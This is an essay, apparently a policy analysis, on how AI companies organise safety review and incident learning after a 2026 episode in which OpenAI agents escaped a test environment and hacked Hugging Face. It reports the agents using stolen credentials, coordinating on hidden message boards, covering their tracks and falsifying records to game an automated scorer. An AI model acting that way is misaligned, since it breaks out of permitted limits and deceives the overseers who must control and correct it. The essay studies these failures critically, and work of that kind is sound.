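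The next day, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, began the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet, used stolen credentials and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

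The merger is hard to blame, because the test environment, the monitoring and the people responsible for them were in place before Chen's memo. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. If oversight failed, it did so mostly while OpenAI still had a Preparedness team. Similarly, the reactor damage at Davis-Besse began before the NRC closed its central office.

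### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no one seemed to have lost a job, and concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

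OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe separate leaders for separate risks. OpenAI adds that these leaders have the same manager. This matters because she can compare their findings and notice what none of them is covering. The head of safety systems had also been responsible for preparedness evaluations before the change, so part of the old reporting line survived.

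Neither account makes clear whether anyone below Jain still has the job of considering all the risks together. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can break into a chemical supplier's ordering system, and the biological specialists find that it can plan a harmful experiment but can't obtain the materials. Each group considers its own finding a moderate danger, but the two abilities together may be much more dangerous. A single team would probably discuss both results in the same meeting. With separate leaders, somebody has to connect the results deliberately, and Jain also has the rest of the safety department to run.

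The July attack required skill at breaking into computers, but it also involved agents communicating with one another without permission and trying to cover their tracks. A cyber specialist might have tested for hacking skill without looking for unauthorised communication or concealment.

### OpenAI's case for integration

Chen argued in the memo that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes to Preparedness would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", and that the company's technical progress required stronger safeguards.

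The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. The agents did their damage during testing, so a separate team that examined finished models before launch could have missed them even if it made no mistakes. Safety staff who help to design the test environment may be able to close an escape route before an agent uses it. They may also hear about odd behaviour from the researchers they work alongside.

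Integration may also give safety staff more power to interrupt research. After the attack, OpenAI paused some work that could run code or reach the internet, and it held back its largest planned training run. Glaese said researchers would have to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, and that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive in charge of both research and safety can give that order directly, while a separate head of safety might have had to persuade somebody else to give it.

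But the same executive can also decide to resume the work. She has to weigh a delay to research against a risk that may never materialise, and she is responsible for both. The shuttle programme's managers were in a similar position when they judged the foam strikes on their own vehicle. The pauses came after a very public failure, when stopping was easiest to defend. A harder test would be a reviewer asking for three more weeks when there has been no recent failure and a competitor has just released a better model.

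OpenAI did stop a release, which is stronger evidence. On 28 September it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an important product that was ready to launch, after internal tests. Jain reportedly said that the model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, and had shown more deception. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

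### Three dismissals and a letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. After the July attack, OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was the main technical contact for their investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Three fired OpenAI employees allege that the company dismissed them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

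- Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) published in full. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
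- Wang said OpenAI accused her of entering an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive.

OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but gave no details. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," the company wrote. METR declined to comment.

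An outsider can't tell which account is right. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was developing its policies on this kind of investigation as it went along. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have legal reasons not to explain a dismissal. But OpenAI could publish the rules that applied in August without discussing anyone's conduct, and this would help to show whether a careful employee could have known the limits.

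The three researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's board members, the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and an advisory council on the company's mission. They made three recommendations, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*: OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones.

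The second recommendation concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Investigators can read this text to find out why an agent misbehaved, so it serves partly as an incident record for an AI company. The researchers feared that newer model designs would make the chain of thought harder to read. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was investing heavily in monitoring.

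The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The dismissals may have made staff more cautious even if all were justified. A colleague who knows only that an investigator's contact was dismissed, apparently over how he talked to the investigators, has good reason to tell them less. OpenAI's staff seem to have had no protection for what they told METR comparable to the legal protection for HSSIB's witnesses.

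### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September, after three and a half years. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reports disagree about his job. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he had led the Safety Systems team since 2024, but Heidecke and then Jain headed safety systems in those years, so he more likely led a smaller group within it. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* says he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases.

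Robinson objected to OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, finds its problems and strengthens the safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that they would grow as models became more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

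Boin and Schulman's objection to treating NASA like an air traffic controller applies here too. Nuclear operators mostly run equipment whose dangers they understand, while each new AI model may behave in ways nobody has seen. But Robinson's comparison fits one part of the work better, because an AI company can leave a model switched off until its test environment is secure, just as a controller can keep a plane on the ground.

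When he left, OpenAI also lost someone who had seen how it described the risks of a dozen models. The reports are public, but the company may no longer have his knowledge of what the authors argued about and left out.

### Outside assessors and a lawsuit

On 16 November OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but so far it hasn't ended that work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to people it hadn't approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

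California sued OpenAI the same day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators full details. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI developer had found the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

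The figure of 80 matters for incident learning, whatever the court decides. Most of those incidents presumably did less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, so they are the kind of near miss that lets an organisation learn without a serious accident. It isn't public how many came before July, or whether anyone at OpenAI had compared them. In recent months the company has gone back through its agents' activity and notified the organisations they affected, which suggests that it didn't identify all the incidents when they happened.

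### The record against the eight parts

| Part | What is public | What outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The framework says which risks OpenAI tests for | Who must look for dangers that involve several kinds of risk |
| Authority to stop or delay | OpenAI paused work in August and cancelled a release in September | Whether reviewers required this or senior managers chose it |
| Access to information | Safety staff work inside the research organisation | Whether they saw the alleged warning signs before July |
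| Independence | Safety staff report to an executive who also has responsibility for research | How often a reviewer has successfully appealed over her head |
| Skilled people | Heidecke, Robinson and the three researchers left within about three months | How many experienced reviewers remain |
| Money | OpenAI says it is spending significantly more on safeguards | How much, and who can cut it |
| Records | OpenAI gave outside investigators internal records of the July attack | Whether staff can search the records of all the other incidents |
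| List of open recommendations | OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' letter | Whether each recommendation has an owner and a deadline |

The evidence is best for the authority to stop work, which OpenAI used at least twice in two months. On 9 November it announced "Control Room", which it described as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. The tool should make a decision to stop easier to carry out, but someone still has to make that decision.

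Safety review at OpenAI looks less independent than it did before July. At NASA, the chains of command for missions and for technical objections meet only at the administrator, whereas the equivalent chains at OpenAI now meet at a vice-president. A reviewer can still turn to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, whose power to halt a release has some legal backing, but a junior employee may hesitate to do so after the dismissals. Korbak said that when he lost his job, OpenAI's head of safety was at the meeting.

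The most obvious loss is the knowledge of the people who left. The five left for different reasons, but between them they had run the department, written its public reports and worked on its largest investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they handed over their work. Korbak says a security guard escorted him from the building, which would probably have left him no time for a long handover.

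OpenAI's finances add to the uncertainty about funding. The company reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. It has promised to spend "significantly more" on responding to misbehaving models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but without giving a sum, which makes this promise less precise than the one it made to the Superalignment team.

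OpenAI could publish a list of open recommendations with little effort. The outside investigators, the dismissed researchers and OpenAI itself, in its technical report, have all identified problems. A list showing which changes the company had made, rejected or postponed would let people check its progress without seeing anything confidential.

### The robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had broken up its robotics team. The researchers joined the main research organisation under Chen, and the hardware and applications staff joined a larger division under Brockman. The change was so recent that the booth OpenAI had reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week stood empty, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team as its general models start running robots*.

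OpenAI gave reasons similar to those it gave for reorganising safety. It said it was trying to speed up its work on robots, not abandon it. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on Sora, its video generator, but they then found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly, so a separate team seemed less useful. The company was also under pressure to cut costs and had already dropped Sora and other projects that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "side quests".

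In *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宋 (2026) argues that OpenAI habitually folds a team into its main work once its leaders decide that the team is no longer on the shortest path to AGI, or that a general model will soon do the same job. 宋 puts the robotics team's age at 166 days, counting from Altman's announcement of OpenAI Robotics, whereas Shao says that OpenAI rebuilt the team in 2024. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020.

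OpenAI treated its video, robotics and catastrophic-risk teams the same way, so it probably has a general preference for large, central teams. That makes it less likely that the company singled out its safety teams. A few well-known cases can't prove this, though, because reporters seldom write about the teams that a company leaves alone.

The habit is riskier for safety review than for robotics. OpenAI can test whether a general model controls a robot as well as a specialised one, and the article on Huxiu cites tests by the chipmaker Nvidia in which Astra did better. If OpenAI is wrong about robotics, its robots will disappoint people, and it can rebuild the team, as it did four years after the first closure. It has published no similar comparison between a single Preparedness team and specialists in separate groups, so if that decision is wrong, the first clear sign may be another incident.

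Under ONR's scheme, a British nuclear operator would treat the two reorganisations differently. It would only have to record the closure of a team with no safety role, but it would have to notify the regulator before moving key safety responsibilities. OpenAI has no such duty, and the public learned about the changes to Preparedness from a newspaper more than two weeks after they reportedly took effect.

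## Other AI companies and outside evaluators

Google, Microsoft and Meta had all broken up or moved teams that checked AI products for harm before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Anthropic regrouped some of its safety researchers in 2026, and xAI lost safety staff around the time SpaceX bought it. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from journalists and company announcements, which usually cover where people went but seldom what happened to the reviews they used to do.

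### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In April 2023 Google merged two of its AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind. A separate Responsible Innovation team checked projects across the company against Google's published AI principles. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up this team after its leader left, and had moved part of it to the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's services. In April 2024 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved responsible-AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building the models.

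Google DeepMind builds Google's most advanced models and also tests them, under a Frontier Safety Framework first published in May 2024. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. It said the release was experimental. The reviewers may have finished on time, with only the publication delayed, but customers had no way of knowing that.

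Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies. According to Platformer, the team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to product teams, leaving about seven. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and the AI red team it set up in 2018. Former members of the closed team said their job had been to show designers how to apply the central office's principles to a particular product. In 2024 Microsoft reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350, but that total could rise even if fewer people were doing the closed team's job. In January 2025 the red team published lessons from testing more than 100 products.

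Meta divided its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products and others joined AI infrastructure, according to The Information. Meta said they would keep working on responsible AI across the company. The team had no protection like the legal order that required Meta's privacy reviews. Meta published a framework for catastrophic risks in February 2025. Later that year it reorganised its AI staff again, as Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the group that took most of the team no longer exists in its 2023 form. Finding the team's old findings would now mean tracing its people through at least two moves.

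### Anthropic and xAI

In early 2026 Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute, led by its co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says the institute combines and expands the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do, and two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder. The institute aims to tell the world what the company is learning, which should make the red team's findings more likely to reach outsiders. But the red team now shares a leader and a budget with economists and social scientists, and a mandate to inform the public doesn't by itself give the team any power over a release.

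On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment belonging to an outside evaluator. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the incidents after it began searching its records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure two days earlier.

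Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, though accounts of the timing differ. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to the incidents, while eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a temporary transfer during an earlier security push. A temporary transfer adds staff quickly, and the engineers may take what they learn back to their products, but any work they leave unfinished can fall to the permanent security team.

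Anthropic made a more durable change to its tests. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. As long as the company keeps running that exercise, it applies the lesson even if the original investigators leave.

The safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was already small. In January 2026, when xAI's Grok chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that three safety staff had left in the preceding weeks. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February. Former employees then told The Verge that little remained of the safety organisation, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. Engineers who are responsible for a risk may take it more seriously than those who leave it to a department, but somebody still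 has to keep the incident records and check old fixes, even if nobody has safety as a main job. The reported departures began before the purchase, so it can't have caused all of them. Neither company's account shows who now does the departed staff's work.

### What the investigators of the July attack received

Outsiders can preserve knowledge that a company might lose when it reorganises. METR tested Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents in March 2026 and took part in a similar test at OpenAI in October. Each test lasted three weeks and found new weaknesses. If either company dissolved its monitoring team, METR would still know about the weaknesses found there.

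The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received:

- about 1.2 million entries from the cache that the agents had used as a message board;
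- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their chains of thought;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- roughly $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model for analysing the data.

They took no payment, had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and couldn't question the prototype that made up about 95% of the agents.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. Their early drafts relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have made attacking look more typical than it was. OpenAI later supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors to check that little was missing. They estimate that they ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

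The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge them. The exercises' designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the exercises had no permitted solution, and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. A new test team, at OpenAI or elsewhere, can use that specific lesson.

Three investigators working for six days would each have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

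The agreed questions left out much of what an incident investigation normally covers. Wijk and colleagues did not examine why OpenAI's safeguards failed, whether its planned fixes would work, or the message boards that agents had used in training since May. Checking OpenAI's own report on the attack was also outside their remit, and they didn't see it before publication. METR had earlier proposed a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

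OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, but it had agreed to let the investigators describe their terms and say whether it had removed anything important. They reported no important cuts beyond those they marked. Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are, which they can't do with most internal incident reports.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month on using outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could observe models during training and talk to staff. It acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators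 should see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, an outside evaluator, had started to receive employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

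OpenAI named its four assessors a month later. The table sets out the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
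| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
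| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has so far carried out its pledge for one evaluator. OpenAI has started a useful programme, but it falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its six-week pilot was due to begin only in early December. A critic told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

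OpenAI has reasons for caution, since an evaluator who can read everything could leak a design worth billions or reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to correct problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice in computer security. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with the attack in July, because a prototype OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Under Transluce's terms, a warning about such a model would reach the board's Safety and Security Committee in full but could not appear in the public report.

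Money could also compromise evaluators, as it did the shuttle's safety reviewers. Transluce and METR don't take payment from OpenAI for these assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture can probably supply more people than a small non-profit, but it could lose more by offending its client.

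### What companies must report by law

A mandatory incident report leaves a record that a company can't lose in a reorganisation. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires them "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines in the table.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
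| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | No routine publication of individual reports |

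The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions matter. It injured nobody, so in California it would probably count only as deception. That category applies if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined was aimed at an automated scorer, not at people, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the category. The European category of cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit, although the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and most of the agents were copies of an internal prototype.

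Both systems mostly leave out near misses. California's annual summary may give the public a count of incidents without enough detail for another company to know what to fix. The European code, however, requires follow-up reports until a case is resolved, so the AI Office should accumulate a detailed record. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

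### How NASA keeps pilots' reports

American aviation has kept near-miss reports outside both the airlines and their regulator for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

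The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works as follows:

1. A pilot who has, for example, descended too early sends NASA a report. The form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details.
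2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots or air traffic controllers, read the report and look for urgent hazards. They may ring the pilot to ask for details.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, so that it no longer holds the pilot's name.
4. If there is a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it, without identifying the pilot. Selected reports go into a public database.
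5. If the FAA later discovers the mistake by other means, the pilot can show the strip. The FAA will normally waive a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had no other in five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million reports. American Airlines absorbed TWA in 2001, but because NASA keeps the database, pilots can still search it for approaches that others have misread. NASA can't order anyone to act on a report. Reporting is also voluntary, so the totals can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens.

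A similar host for AI might have helped in 2026. Agents at OpenAI were using unauthorised message boards from May. An engineer who noticed them could have sent the host a short account, and the host could have warned other companies to check their own tests. Anthropic, whose first break-in was in April, didn't start checking until late July. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a handful of companies build such models and a few technical details could identify the source. The engineer would also need a legal exemption from any confidentiality agreement. The host could be a government AI institute if it had no role in enforcement.

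### What outsiders can still lose

Outside investigators depend on people inside the company to explain what the data mean. At OpenAI, METR's main technical contact was one of three researchers the company dismissed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account. Even so, an evaluator who loses a contact has to find another employee who knows how the records were made and is willing to explain them.

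Confidentiality terms also limit what outside evaluators can share. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied non-public information and then approved what METR could disclose. An evaluator who has seen the same flaw at two companies may be unable to warn a third. Contracts should therefore state what evaluators may keep and whom they may warn after their access ends.

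Evaluators reorganise too, as METR did in 2023 when it left another research centre and became independent. In 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets will attract more such attempts.

Public incident databases avoid most of these restrictions because they rely on published information, but they also repeat its errors. The OECD's monitor, for example, is built on news articles. The AI-generated summary in its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* presents the closure of the Preparedness team as fact, although OpenAI denies it. Even if such an entry has ten articles attached, they may all rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources.
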